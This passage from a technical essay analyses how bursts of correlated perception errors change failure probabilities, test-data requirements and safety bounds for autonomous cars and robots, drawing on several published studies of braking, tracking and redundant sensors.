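in units of one frame's drift, squared. For p = 0.05 this is 0.058 with independent errors and 2.25 at a = 0.8, about 39 times as much. The expression also keeps growing as a approaches 1, so this measure has no worst burst length. A peak appears only when the question is whether a drift limit is ever exceeded, because a very bad burst then counts the same as one that only just passes the limit. An experiment that scores a drone by its average tracking error should therefore find that longer bursts are always worse, even if an experiment with the same drone that counts crashes would find a peak.

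### When the object comes back

So far a burst has ended with the first correct frame, but for many controllers its effects last longer. An automatic emergency brake typically works from the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. The speed comes from a tracker, which needs at least two detections matched to the same object. If the object vanishes for long enough that the tracker drops it, the next detection starts a new track with no history, and the controller has to estimate the time to collision from scratch. The car is then effectively blind to the obstacle for the length of the gap plus a restart delay.

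*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) reports simulations of motorway driving. The paper studies deliberate interference with laser scanners, but the controllers receive only a list of objects, so a natural failure that produced the same list would have the same effect. The simulated car had an emergency brake that triggered at a time to collision of 1.2 seconds and a cruise control that kept a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the vehicle ahead. When perception worked, there were no collisions in motorway following. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the list for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3% of trials. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as new. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and the smallest time to collision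 fell from 1.9 seconds to 0.7.

Ganiuly and colleagues measured the 0.6 seconds from the moment the true distance crossed the braking threshold, so it includes any part of the gap that fell after that moment as well as the restart delay. Still, the example car would crash with a delay that long, because it can go without brakes for only 0.48 seconds.

The restart delay reduces the tolerated gap. Suppose the example car's tracker drops a lost object at once and needs two correct frames to recover, during which the car can't brake. Three misses in a row then cost five frames, so the tolerated gap falls from five to three. Two misses with one or two correct frames between them also cost at least five, because the second miss comes before the car has been able to brake again. Over 100 frames with p = 0.05, the failure probability changes as follows:

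| | No restart delay | Restart delay of two frames |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors | 0.00003 | 0.34 |
| Persistence 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The restart delay multiplies the failure probability by about 12,000 when errors are independent, because scattered misses that were harmless without the delay now often fall close enough together to keep the car from braking. When errors persist, the delay raises the failure probability by less than half, since most misses were already next to each other. With the delay, the independent estimate is still too low, but only by about 30%. The average burst length that makes failure most likely also drops from five frames to about three.

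In one of Piazzoni and colleagues' 2020 tests, the simulated perception detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame, but with some probability per frame it lost the track and treated the pedestrian as a new object. They built the test to imitate the failure behind a fatal accident in March 2018, when an experimental car hit a jaywalking pedestrian. Safety fell as the probability of losing the track rose. When it was near 0.5, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it didn't predict that the car and the pedestrian would cross paths and didn't brake.

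Frequent interruptions were therefore more dangerous than rare long ones with the pedestrian, whereas with the vehicle ahead they had been easier to handle. The paper's explanation is that the vehicle was already in the car's path, so its position was enough, while the danger from the pedestrian could only be foreseen from the pedestrian's movement. Estimating speed takes several good frames in a row, and when every frame has to be right, assuming independence is pessimistic. If the estimate takes five frames and the track breaks in half of all frames independently, a usable speed is available 3% of the time. If the same number of breaks come in clusters with a persistence of 0.8, it is available 20% of the time. A tracker that allows for persistent misses, like the one Motro and Ghosh built, should also lose fewer tracks.

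Ganiuly and colleagues found that when detections flickered from frame to frame, the car's braking oscillated in 52.4% of trials, and in 61.2% of trials in which another vehicle cut in. Phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway trials, and nearly three-quarters of those phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds. In German traffic, however, Oboril and colleagues found that phantoms had to last a second or more to have a noticeable effect, so the duration a car can tolerate probably depends heavily on its controller.

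They then changed the controllers and left perception alone. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking cut false braking by 63.7%. Slowing down whenever perception became unstable cut the motorway crash rate from 27.3% to 9.4% and made journeys 6.8% longer. The three-frame rule also applies to a real vehicle that has just reappeared, so it can lengthen the restart, an effect not captured in the separate figures.

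Several details make these results less reliable. The baseline had 120 trials per scenario, but no whole number of trials out of 120 gives 27.3%, so that figure must come from a different number of trials. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of the baseline trials, although the brake triggers at a time to collision of 1.2 seconds and the smallest in any of those trials was 1.6 seconds. The brake uses perceived distances, which may explain the discrepancy. The paper also concludes that the consistency of errors over time matters more than their size, but its own figures make that hard to judge. Overestimating the distance by a constant 20% delayed braking by 0.5 seconds, almost as much as a disappearing vehicle did, and a constant error is also completely consistent over time.

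### Two wrong estimates at the same moment

Errors can also depend on each other within a single frame. Baral (2026), in *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose*, simulated a robot that crosses the path of a moving obstacle. One module estimates the obstacle's position, with a typical error of 0.30 metres, and another its velocity, with a typical error of 0.20 metres per second. The robot predicts where the obstacle will be some time H later by adding H times the velocity to the position. With ρ as the correlation between the two errors, and σ_p and σ_v as their standard deviations, the variance of the prediction error is

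σ_p² + H²σ_v² + 2Hρσ_pσ_v.

Assuming independence drops the last term. For a prediction three seconds ahead, the assumed spread is 0.67 metres whatever the value of ρ, while the true spread is 0.88 metres at ρ = +0.9 and 0.35 metres at ρ = −0.9.

Every 0.2 seconds, the robot goes on if it calculates a collision risk below 5% and otherwise stops and calculates again. Baral simulated 30,000 crossings for each setting and used the same obstacles and the same errors whether the robot assumed independence or knew the true correlation:

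| Correlation of the two errors | Collisions per 10,000, independence assumed | Collisions per 10,000, true correlation known | Steps spent stopped, independence assumed | Steps spent stopped, true correlation known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.9 | 1.7 | 164.0 | 10.9 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| +0.9 | 39.7 | 8.7 | 12.4 | 14.9 |

With positive correlation, assuming independence makes the robot overconfident, and it collides 4.6 times as often. With negative correlation, the same assumption makes it too cautious, so it stops more and hardly ever collides. The most dangerous robot in the table has correct probabilities. Because it correctly treats its predictions as precise, it presumably goes through narrower openings and uses more of the risk that its 5% limit allows.

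The distortion was larger when the robot accepted less risk. At a correlation of +0.9, assuming independence multiplied collisions by about 7 when the robot accepted a 1% risk, and by 1.8 when it accepted 10%. The ratio at 1% rests on small counts, since a rate of 1.7 collisions per 10,000 crossings means five collisions in 30,000.

If the velocity is computed from successive positions, its error will naturally be positively correlated with the position error, because a position that is too far forward also makes the velocity too high. If position errors in successive frames have correlation r, as in the steering loop, the correlation between the position and velocity errors is √((1 − r)/2). This correlation is 0.71 for independent position errors and 0.22 at r = 0.9, so it weakens as position errors last longer.

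Errors in Baral's simulation are independent from one step to the next, so it doesn't test persistence, which could change the result in either direction. The robot gets a fresh estimate every 0.2 seconds. If it wrongly judges the way clear, the next estimate may correct it, but with lasting errors it would keep making the same mistake until it reached the crossing. If it has correctly stopped, however, each fresh estimate is another chance to wrongly judge the way clear, as with the guard that retakes the taxiing aircraft's picture until one passes.

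### Looking for the worst burst length

None of these experiments varies the average burst length at a fixed error rate and reports how often the system fails at each length. Ganiuly and colleagues report a crash rate only for all gaps above 0.4 seconds combined, and the simulations in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* vary how often misses begin. Cleaveland and colleagues' braking study does not vary how long the detector's errors last. The predicted peak at the tolerated gap is therefore still untested, and the finding that long gaps are dangerous neither supports nor contradicts it.

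A test wouldn't need a large simulation. In the worked case, the failure probability is 0.14 when bursts average two frames, 0.35 at five frames and 0.22 at twenty. With 30 trials per setting, the minimum in the 2020 experiments, the expected counts are about ten crashes at the five-frame peak and six or seven at twenty frames, and chance could easily hide that difference. With 500 trials, the number in the 2023 experiments, the expected counts are 173 and 109, which is a clear difference. Confirming the failure probability for independent errors would be much harder, since 100,000 trials would produce about three crashes.

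Data from the 2020 trials may already be enough to answer part of this question. The average times before a switch went up to ten seconds, probably well beyond the gap that a car following another can tolerate. Piazzoni and colleagues could use the chain's two settings to regroup the existing trials by the average gap they had chosen instead of the longest gap that occurred. With so few trials per experiment, they might have to pool neighbouring settings to see a peak.

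## Recorded frames, test drives and safety targets

The calculations so far have treated the per-frame error rate p as known. In practice, engineers estimate it from recorded frames, and the usual formula for the margin of error assumes that those frames are independent too. Assuming independence can therefore distort a failure probability twice, first through the margin of error on p and again when p is used to calculate the failure probability of a whole trajectory.

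### What a recorded frame is worth

Suppose a tester records 10,000 frames and the detector is wrong in 500 of them, so the estimate of p is 0.05. If the frames are independent, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.0022, and the 95% confidence interval is 4.6% to 5.4%.

In the two-state chain, frames j steps apart have correlation c^j, where c = a − b. Correlated frames partly repeat each other, so the measured rate varies more from one recording to the next than the formula allows. For a long recording, adding up the correlations multiplies the variance by

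1 + 2(c + c² + c³ + ...) = (1 + c)/(1 − c).

The recording therefore tells the tester as much about p as

n(1 − c)/(1 + c)

independent frames would. This is its effective sample size. In the worked case a = 0.8 and b = 0.0105, so c = 0.789, and 10,000 frames carry the information of about 1,200 (1,176, to be exact). The standard error rises to 0.0064 and the interval widens to between 3.8% and 6.2%. The ordinary interval is 2.9 times too narrow. Its nominal confidence is 95%, but it would contain the true error rate in only about half of such recordings.

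At a = 0.8, the 500 wrong frames belong to about 100 bursts, so the tester has seen only about 100 separate events.

The persistence a is easier to estimate. In the chain, each wrong frame is an independent trial of whether the next frame is also wrong, so the ordinary binomial formula applies. With 500 wrong frames, it gives a range of about 0.765 to 0.835 for a.

If 10,000 independent frames contain no error, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.0003. With a persistence of 0.8, the limit is 0.0015, five times as high, because errors that come in bursts are easier to miss. But a recording without errors contains no information about persistence, so the limit depends on a value that the tester has to assume.

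The formula also assumes that the correlation between frames fades as they get further apart in time, which doesn't happen under lasting conditions. In the low-sun example, most of the misses fall on 5% of the trajectories, and any two frames of the same trajectory have a correlation of 0.63, however far apart they are. If the tester records 100 trajectories of 100 frames each, the effective sample size is 158, but putting the correlation between neighbouring frames into the chain's formula would give about 2,270. Recording 1,000 trajectories of ten frames each would raise the effective sample size to about 1,500 with no extra frames, so it is usually better to record more cars than to record the same car for longer. Cleaveland and colleagues' 181,000 frames all show the same red Toyota.

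Salay and colleagues use the ordinary formula, with the number of frames as the sample size. If their frames were as persistent as those in the worked case, the upper limit on p in ordinary scenes would rise from 0.067 to 0.095, and the bound on dangerous approaches would rise from 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 2,000. These figures still assume that the misses during an approach are independent. The paper doesn't report how many different cars the frames show, so the real correction could be smaller or larger.

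Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, thin out the frames by distance instead. They assume that frames less than a metre apart are probably strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres, so they count one useful test frame for every 1 to 10 metres driven. They call this assumption ad hoc, but it fits the worked case rather well, where one effective frame per 8.5 recorded frames, at 1.1 metres per frame, is one every 9.4 metres. Ten metres would be far too short if the detector kept missing a car because of its paint.

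### A safety target as a miss rate

Engineers also assume independence when they work backwards from a safety target. Oboril and colleagues estimate that a human driver has a severe accident about once every 100,000 hours, and suggest that automated vehicles should be 10 to 100 times better. The stricter end of that range is one failure in 10 million hours. Suppose, as a worst case, that there is always a stopped car ahead, that the system works at 10 frames a second, and that it tolerates a gap of five frames.

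At 36,000 frames per hour, ten million hours contain 3.6 × 10^11 frames. If only one dangerous burst may start in that time, the allowed onset rate is 1/(3.6 × 10^11), or about 2.8 × 10^-12 per frame.

If the detector misses each frame independently with probability p, bursts of at least five misses start at a rate of (1 − p)p^5 per frame. Setting that equal to 2.8 × 10^-12 gives p = 0.0049, so the detector may miss up to about one frame in 200.

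With persistent errors, the rate is p(1 − a)a^4. For a = 0.8, this is p × 0.2 × 0.4096 = 0.082p. Setting this to the same value gives p = 3.4 × 10^-11, or about 3 misses in 100 billion frames. This requirement is about 140 million times stricter than the one for independent errors.

The second figure can be checked by converting it to hours. At that miss rate, the detector produces one wrong frame per 820,000 hours on average. Bursts average five frames, so a burst begins every 4.1 million hours. Since 41% of bursts reach five frames, a dangerous burst occurs once every 10 million hours.

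| Persistence a | Allowed miss rate, tolerated gap of 5 | Allowed miss rate, tolerated gap of 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| equal to p (independent) | 0.0049 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 × 10^-11 | 4.6 × 10^-8 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 × 10^-11 | 2.5 × 10^-10 |

The requirement tightens long before errors become very persistent. At a = 0.1, where only one wrong frame in ten is followed by another, the allowed rate for a gap of five is already 3 in 100 million. The last column shows the effect of a tracker like that of Salay and colleagues. If errors were independent, a car with such a tracker could meet the target with a detector that misses 15% of frames. At a = 0.8, the tracker loosens the requirement about sevenfold, but the detector still has to be almost perfect.

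No one could build or test a detector to a miss rate of 3 in 100 billion, and a figure that small is a sign that p is the wrong quantity to specify. A detector might miss 0.4% of frames through isolated glitches, which rarely hit consecutive frames, and also have a much rarer fault that lasts for seconds. Its p would be about 0.4% whether that fault occurred once an hour or once a century. A limit on how often bursts of five or more missed frames may start would distinguish these two cases.

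### Counting bursts on test drives

In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) present a test plan that works with burst rates. They ask how long a car has to drive before its makers can trust a sensor. They start from the standard model, which assumes that every measurement cycle (one frame) has the same small probability of error and that the number of errors in a drive follows a Poisson distribution. They reject both assumptions for sensors such as laser scanners and radar.

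They split the causes by duration. Dark objects, gusts of rain and a low sun last for seconds and make errors in neighbouring frames dependent. They treat general weather conditions, which last for minutes or hours, as a change in the error rate.

For the short effects, Berk and colleagues count bursts of wrong frames instead of single frames. Let λ_j be the hourly rate of bursts with at least j wrong frames. λ_j equals λ_(j−1) times the probability that a burst that has lasted j − 1 frames continues for another. In the worked case, λ_1 is 360 bursts an hour and λ_5 is 360 × 0.8^4 = 147. With independent errors and the same p, λ_1 would be 1,710 and λ_5 about 0.01. The method allows a different continuation probability at each length, so it doesn't need the two-state chain's constant a. Dangerous bursts are rare and far apart, so the number of them in a long drive is treated as a Poisson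 count even though errors in nearby frames are dependent.

Their assumed target is 10^-7 dangerous errors an hour, or one in 10 million hours. To be 95% sure that a sensor meets it, they need 19.2 million hours of driving, or about 2,200 years, without a dangerous event. One event in that time would double the upper limit on the error rate. They divide the hours among weather conditions according to how common each is in a hypothetical region, which puts 960,000 hours in snow.

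The 19.2 million hours depend on the statistical method but not on persistence, since the target already refers to whole events. Berk and colleagues use a standard "uninformative" prior (a description of what the tester believes before the test), which they call conservative. But they also mention a second weak prior that, like an ordinary significance test, gives 30 million hours for this target, so their choice reduces the driving by about a third.

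If frames were independent, the tester could measure λ_1, for which there is plenty of data, and calculate λ_5 from it. When errors persist across frames, the tester also needs the continuation probabilities, and has very few examples from which to estimate them for long bursts.

### Linking frames to accidents

Nobody can drive 19 million hours for every new version of a detector, so safety arguments need a formula that relates per-frame error rates to accidents. Salay and colleagues call theirs a *linking expression*. It uses the per-frame error rates to bound the probability of a dangerous pattern of errors. Their safety argument then multiplies this bound by the probability that the pattern causes a crash, which they cautiously set to 1, and by the exposure, which is the share of frames in which an approach to a stopped car ends. They assume one such approach every 500 metres, which at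 1.1 metres per frame gives an exposure of 0.0022.

The result is at most 2.2 × 10^-7 misperception crashes per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, that allows a crash every 126 hours, and crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the bound. The bound is cautious by design, so the car wouldn't necessarily crash this often, but the argument falls far short of any plausible safety target even with independent errors.

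For a stopped car, the linking expression is the binomial formula behind their bound of 1 in 90,000. If the miss rate were at the same upper limit of 0.067 but misses had a persistence of 0.8, the probability of 14 misses in a row alone would be about 3.4%, roughly 3,000 times their figure for 14 misses anywhere in the approach.

The framework can account for this because Salay and colleagues allow a different expression for each condition, and they say that typical and unusual cars need separate ones. For a car that the detector never sees, the probability is 1, so the argument depends on the share of such cars on the road. If that share were 1 in 10,000, the bound for ordinary scenes would rise about tenfold, and their test set of 1,479 frames is not enough to establish that the share is lower.

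Oboril and colleagues, at Intel and its driving-technology company Mobileye, estimate the mean time between failures, where a failure is a collision. They multiply the hourly rate of severe perception errors by the share of driving time in which such an error would cause a collision, and assume that the two are independent. From drone recordings of German motorways they find that a car spends about 20% of its time in such situations. (Their text gives 17.6%, but the values in their table add up to 19.9%.)

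To estimate the error rate, they tested PointPillars, the same laser-scan detector that Salay and colleagues used, on 1.4 hours of recordings from Lyft. It made three dangerous misses, which together lasted 17 frames. They counted each frame as an error, which gives 12.1 errors an hour (the paper prints "errors/second") and a collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting the three misses instead would give a collision about every 2.3 hours.

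Here the independence assumption is pessimistic, because the model treats every wrong frame as a new situation that can cause its own collision, as if a single wrong frame were always enough. The assumption also makes the predicted collision rate depend on the camera's frame rate. The Lyft recordings have five frames a second. At ten frames a second, the same three misses would last about 34 frames instead of 17, and the predicted rate would double. The assumption also makes the confidence interval too narrow. With 17 independent errors, the upper end of the 95% interval is 2.7 times the lower end, but with three events it is 14 times.

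Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that one miss lasting 500 frames and 100 misses lasting five frames each produce the same error rate, although the consequences in traffic would be very different. They planned to add the duration of errors to the model.

Some of the same researchers took a different approach in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022). Their model assigns the failure probability to a whole hazard, such as a slow vehicle close ahead. A new hazard begins about 18 seconds after the last one ends, a figure also taken from the German motorway recordings. For each hazard, the model decides with a single random draw, at a fixed probability, whether the perception system overlooks it.

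Under the model, a car that overlooks one hazard in 10,000 has an almost 2% probability of having an accident in 9,100 hours, a little over a year of non-stop driving. In that time the car meets about 1.5 million hazards and overlooks about 150 of them, and each overlooked hazard has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 of leading to an accident.

In the Lyft recordings, PointPillars overlooks objects for anywhere from a few frames to about 50. Popov and colleagues varied the average duration from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds, tried durations ten times longer, and saw no visible effect on safety. They conclude that the duration doesn't need a precise estimate. That conclusion follows from their model, in which an overlooked hazard is equally likely to end in an accident whether it stays overlooked for a tenth of a second or half a minute. The example car can survive a gap of 0.3 seconds, but a gap of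 0.8 seconds can kill its passengers.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, by Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), extends the model to eight driving states, which combine fast or slow driving, open road or intersection, and braking or not braking. The probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours is about 1 in 1,000 if one hazard in 1,000 is overlooked, and ten times lower if one in 10,000 is. They again claim that the delay hardly matters, and the claim has the same cause as before. They also keep all rates constant over time, which they call a simplification.

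| | What counts as a failure | Errors within one hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salay and colleagues | 14 missed frames out of 55 | independent from frame to frame |
| Oboril and colleagues | one wrong frame in a dangerous situation | each frame is a new situation |
| Popov and colleagues (2022 and 2025) | one overlooked hazard | one draw per hazard, and duration has no effect on the outcome |

Drawing once per hazard avoids raising an error rate to a power, so the answer can't be wrong by the factors of thousands or millions that come from p^k. The expected number of accidents is the number of hazards times the average accident probability per hazard, even if the hazards aren't independent of each other.

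The 2025 paper describes its input probabilities of overlooking a hazard as very optimistic by the standard of image classification benchmarks, but those benchmarks are based on single images. In the worked case, the probability that the detector misses all of the first five frames of a hazard is 2% if errors persist and 1 in 3.2 million if they are independent. Anyone who derives a probability per hazard from a score per image therefore has to make an assumption about whether errors persist, which is the original problem. Measuring the probability per hazard directly requires recordings of whole encounters with hazards.

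### Redundant sensors and networks

The same multiplication is used across sensors as well as frames. The reduction in testing that *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* predicts from nearly independent sensing systems depends on it.

Berk and colleagues calculate how much depends on that "nearly". They take three identical sensors that vote, so that the system is wrong whenever at least two of them are, and ask how long each sensor has to drive without a dangerous error before the whole system meets the target of 10^-7 an hour:

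| Correlation between the sensors' errors | Error-free driving needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 hours |
| 1 (always wrong together) | 19.2 million hours |

For such rare errors, the correlation is almost exactly the probability that one sensor is wrong given that another one is. If each sensor makes one error in 10 million hours, the probability of an error in a given 0.05-second cycle is about 1.4 × 10^-12. A correlation of only 1 in 100,000 makes a sensor about 7 million times more likely to be wrong when another one is, and it raises the voting system's error rate by the same factor.

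Even the 40-hour figure is valid only if errors are independent over time. Berk and colleagues calculate the chance that two sensors are wrong in the same cycle, which is correct if each error lasts one cycle. If errors last five cycles, errors in two sensors overlap whenever they start within four cycles of each other. That gives nine possible offsets instead of one, so overlaps are nine times as common. To compensate, each sensor would need an error rate three times lower, which would take 120 hours of driving to demonstrate.

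Berk and colleagues expect that showing a low correlation will take extra driving, but leave the amount to later work. The direct way to measure the correlation is to drive with all three sensors and wait for two of them to be wrong at once. The voting system fails when that happens, so measuring the correlation this way would take roughly as long as testing the whole system, which is 19 million hours. Tests that cause errors on purpose, for example with dark objects or artificial rain, could be much shorter, but the tester has to know which conditions cause errors.

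Gottschalk and colleagues, at the University of Wuppertal, tested whether neural networks make independent errors. They first estimated how much labelled data independence would save. Using German road deaths in 2019, they calculated that direct evidence of better-than-human driving would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's annual economic output. Two independent networks, either of which could detect another road user on its own, would reduce the requirement to about 52 million frames, and three would reduce it to about 1.5 million.

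They then trained increasingly diverse networks to classify images, using separate training data, different architectures and different starting weights. Even the errors of the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.60. If two such networks have the same small error rate, when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. A second network then removes only about 40% of the errors, and the requirement on each network loosens by less than a factor of two.

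They also trained groups of up to five networks with a penalty for making the same mistakes. This could bring the average correlation down to zero, but in their preliminary experiments the individual networks got worse. Giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not by enough to cut the required test data as much as independent errors would.

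The images came from small academic collections, so 0.60 is weak evidence of how often a camera and a radar on a real car fail together. Sensors that use different physical signals could well have less correlated errors. But the correlation would have to be thousands of times smaller than 0.60 to shorten Berk and colleagues' test drive to 5,900 hours, and networks that process the same image have correlations far above that.

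## Failure bounds that do not assume independence

Showing that errors are nearly independent can take as much driving as testing the whole system. An engineer can instead calculate an upper limit on the failure probability that holds however the errors depend on each other. Such a limit is either loose or needs data that a confusion matrix doesn't contain.

### Limits from the per-frame error rate

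By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With a per-frame error rate of p, the probability of at least one error in n frames is therefore at most np, and it equals np if no trajectory contains more than one error. For p = 0.001 and n = 100, the bound is 0.1, while independent errors give 0.095. If errors are rare and a single one is fatal, dropping the independence assumption raises the estimate only slightly.

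For a system that fails after k consecutive wrong frames, the bound comes from counting wrong frames. A trajectory contains np of them on average. Suppose a share P of trajectories contains a burst of at least k. Each of those has at least k wrong frames, so the average over all trajectories is at least kP. That means kP ≤ np, or

P ≤ np/k.

If k divides n and np/k is at most 1, p alone cannot give an upper bound below np/k. Suppose the trajectory is divided into n/k blocks of k frames. With probability np/k, all the frames in one block, chosen uniformly at random, are wrong and the rest are correct. Otherwise, every frame is correct. Each frame is then wrong with probability (np/k) × (k/n) = p, and the failure probability is exactly np/k.

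For p = 0.001, n = 100 and k = 5, the figures are:

| Assumption about the errors | Failure probability |
| --- | --- |
| Independent | about 10^-13 |
| Two-state chain with a = 0.8 | about 0.008 |
| None | at most 0.02 |

The bound is only about 2.4 times the chain's figure. The chain's figure is lower because 59% of its bursts end before the fifth frame, and the rest usually last longer than the five frames needed for a failure.

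The same argument works if the k wrong frames don't have to be consecutive, as in Salay and colleagues' definition of danger. With their upper limit of 0.067 for p, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is at most 55 × 0.067/14 = 0.26, compared with the 1 in 90,000 they calculate by assuming independence. Their test data can't rule out one dangerous approach in four unless something is known about how the misses are distributed.

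The bound gives no information once np/k reaches 1, as it does for p = 0.05, n = 100 and k = 5. It is most useful for very rare errors. To meet the target of one dangerous burst in 10 million hours, the miss rate must be at most 1.4 × 10^-11 under the bound and at most 3.4 × 10^-11 under the two-state chain with a = 0.8. Knowing the persistence loosens the requirement by only a factor of 2.4.

Both bounds require the error rate in the frames that the closed-loop system encounters, which a fixed set of test images may not represent. For the braking car, a recording made while driving towards an obstacle at constant speed partly solves this problem. The car doesn't brake until the first detection, so the recorded images match those the detector would receive up to that point, but not afterwards.

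A tester who has counted bursts can calculate a tighter bound, because the probability of at least one dangerous burst is at most the average number of dangerous bursts per trajectory. In the worked case (p = 0.05, a = 0.8, 100 frames, a tolerated gap of five), that average is 0.41 and the true failure probability is 0.35. The bound holds for any dependence between bursts, but the tester must have seen enough long bursts to estimate how often they occur.

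### When an interval model covers dependent errors

Cleaveland and colleagues' proof assumes that the detection probability depends only on the car's state. Even so, the interval Markov decision process they built for emergency braking can cover dependent errors, because the model checker selects the worst value in the interval separately at every step.

The model's worst-case failure probability is an upper limit on the real one if, given the whole history of the trajectory so far, the probability of an error in the next frame always lies inside the interval for the current state. The proof is by induction on the number of frames left. Let V_m(s) be the worst-case failure probability from state s with m frames left. With no frames left, it is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, as in the real system. Suppose V_{m−1} is an upper limit on the real failure probability for every possible history.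 With m frames left, the real failure probability is an average of the real probabilities with m − 1 frames left, weighted by the chances of moving to each next state. The condition guarantees that these chances are among those the model checker maximizes over, so V_m(s) is also an upper limit.

Intervals fitted to labelled images usually break this condition, because their width reflects only the limited number of images. Take the low-sun example, in which the detector misses 80% of frames on 5% of trajectories and 1% on the rest, for an average of 4.95%. With 10,000 frames at some distance, each from a different trajectory, the 95% interval is 4.5% to 5.4%. The 81% share of hard trajectories among cars that have just missed the obstacle once comes from Bayes' rule:

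0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.81.

The probability of a miss on the second frame is then 0.81 × 0.8 + 0.19 × 0.01 = 0.65, twelve times the top of the interval. If the first frame was correct, the same calculation gives 1.8%, below the bottom of the interval.

An interval that covers the per-frame miss probability after every history would have to run from 1% to 80%. The worst-case probability of missing ten frames in a row is then 0.8^10, or 11%, about 20 times the true 0.5%. The upper bound on the probability of at least one miss in ten frames is almost 100%, while the true value is 14%.

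### Storing the last result

The intervals can be narrower if the model's state includes more of the history. The simplest addition is whether perception was wrong on the last frame. This doubles the number of states, and the tester estimates the error probabilities from pairs of consecutive frames.

If the errors follow the two-state chain, adding the last result to the state is enough. In the worked case, a memoryless interval would have to run from 0.0105 to 0.8 to cover every history, and the worst-case probability of five wrong frames in a row over 100 frames would be practically 1. With the last result included, 10,000 recorded frames put the onset probability between 0.008 and 0.013 and the persistence between 0.765 and 0.835. The worst-case failure probability is then about 0.45, compared with a true value of 0.35.

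If the model stores the current burst length, up to the tolerated gap, the bound also covers errors whose chance of continuing depends on how long they have lasted. But the tester then needs a separate interval for each length. In the worked case, 10,000 frames contain about 100 bursts, and only about 50 last at least four frames, so the interval for the chance of continuing to a fifth frame is wide.

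A short memory helps much less if the cause lasts for the whole trajectory. In the low-sun example, a car that has just missed one frame after three correct ones has a 3.7% chance of missing the next, while a car that has just missed two in a row has an 80% chance. Storing only the last result puts both cars in the same state, and the interval for that state must cover about 1% to 80%. If the state includes the sun's position, each trajectory has a fixed miss rate of 80% or 1%, and the calculation gives the correct 0.5% for ten misses.

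### Proofs that include the lighting

Watson and colleagues apply this idea to TaxiNet. They divide the images into bright and dark and compute a separate confusion matrix for each group. A scenario is a fixed number of steps in one condition, here 20 steps in bright or dark light. For each scenario, they use PRISM to calculate the probabilities, from every starting state, of failing and of ending in each non-failure state. Multiplying the matrices of these probabilities gives the failure probability for any sequence of scenarios.

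They also calculate a pooled version, in which the lighting is drawn afresh at every step in proportion to the number of bright and dark images. The results for 40 steps are the highest failure probabilities over all starting distributions that put at least 90% of aircraft in the stated position:

| Lighting | Start on the centre line, pointing straight | Start far to the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
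| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.399 |

For an aircraft that starts on the centre line, the pooled model overstates the failure probability tenfold in bright light and understates it by almost half in the dark. Its average over all trajectories may still be about right. If the images are those that Păsăreanu and colleagues used, TaxiNet's accuracies of 91% in bright light, 54% in the dark and 70% overall imply that about 57% of the images were dark. If that share of trajectories took place entirely in the dark and the rest entirely in bright light, the failure probability would be about 0.33, compared with 0.31 in the pooled model. But about 96% of the failures would happen in the dark, so an operator could avoid most of them by taxiing only in daylight.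 The pooled model cannot show this because it does not separate failures by lighting.

Often nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. For this case, Watson and colleagues derive a rule that covers every order. They look for a requirement on the aircraft's distribution over states, and a probability ε, with two properties. If the requirement holds when a scenario starts, the probability of failing during that scenario is at most ε. And the requirement then holds again at the end, among the aircraft that haven't failed. Any sequence of m scenarios that starts from such a distribution fails with probability at most

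1 − (1 − ε)^m.

An automatic solver checks whether the two properties hold for a guessed value of ε, and the guess is raised until they do. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, this gives ε = 0.306. The failure probability is then at most 0.52 for two scenarios and 0.97 for ten. For bright scenarios alone, ε = 0.01 works, and the bound for ten scenarios is 0.10.

Their other example, a simulated model race car that steers by laser scans, shows how loose the rule can be. From a good starting position, the car fails during four consecutive right turns with probability at most 0.069. For any mixture of right turns and straight segments, the rule gives ε = 0.13 per segment, which makes the bound for four segments 0.43. This bound is higher partly because it also covers worse starting positions. For straight segments alone, ε is 0, so the rule proves that the modelled car never fails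 on a track of any length.

This rule can multiply probabilities without assuming independence because ε limits the failure probability of each scenario given no failure in any of the previous ones. But within a scenario, the estimate still depends only on the lighting and the aircraft's current state, so a shadow that lasts several seconds would invalidate the proof unless it were added as a separate condition. Watson and colleagues say that their models are high-level abstractions and that readers should treat the probabilities with caution.

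### Checking a model against new data

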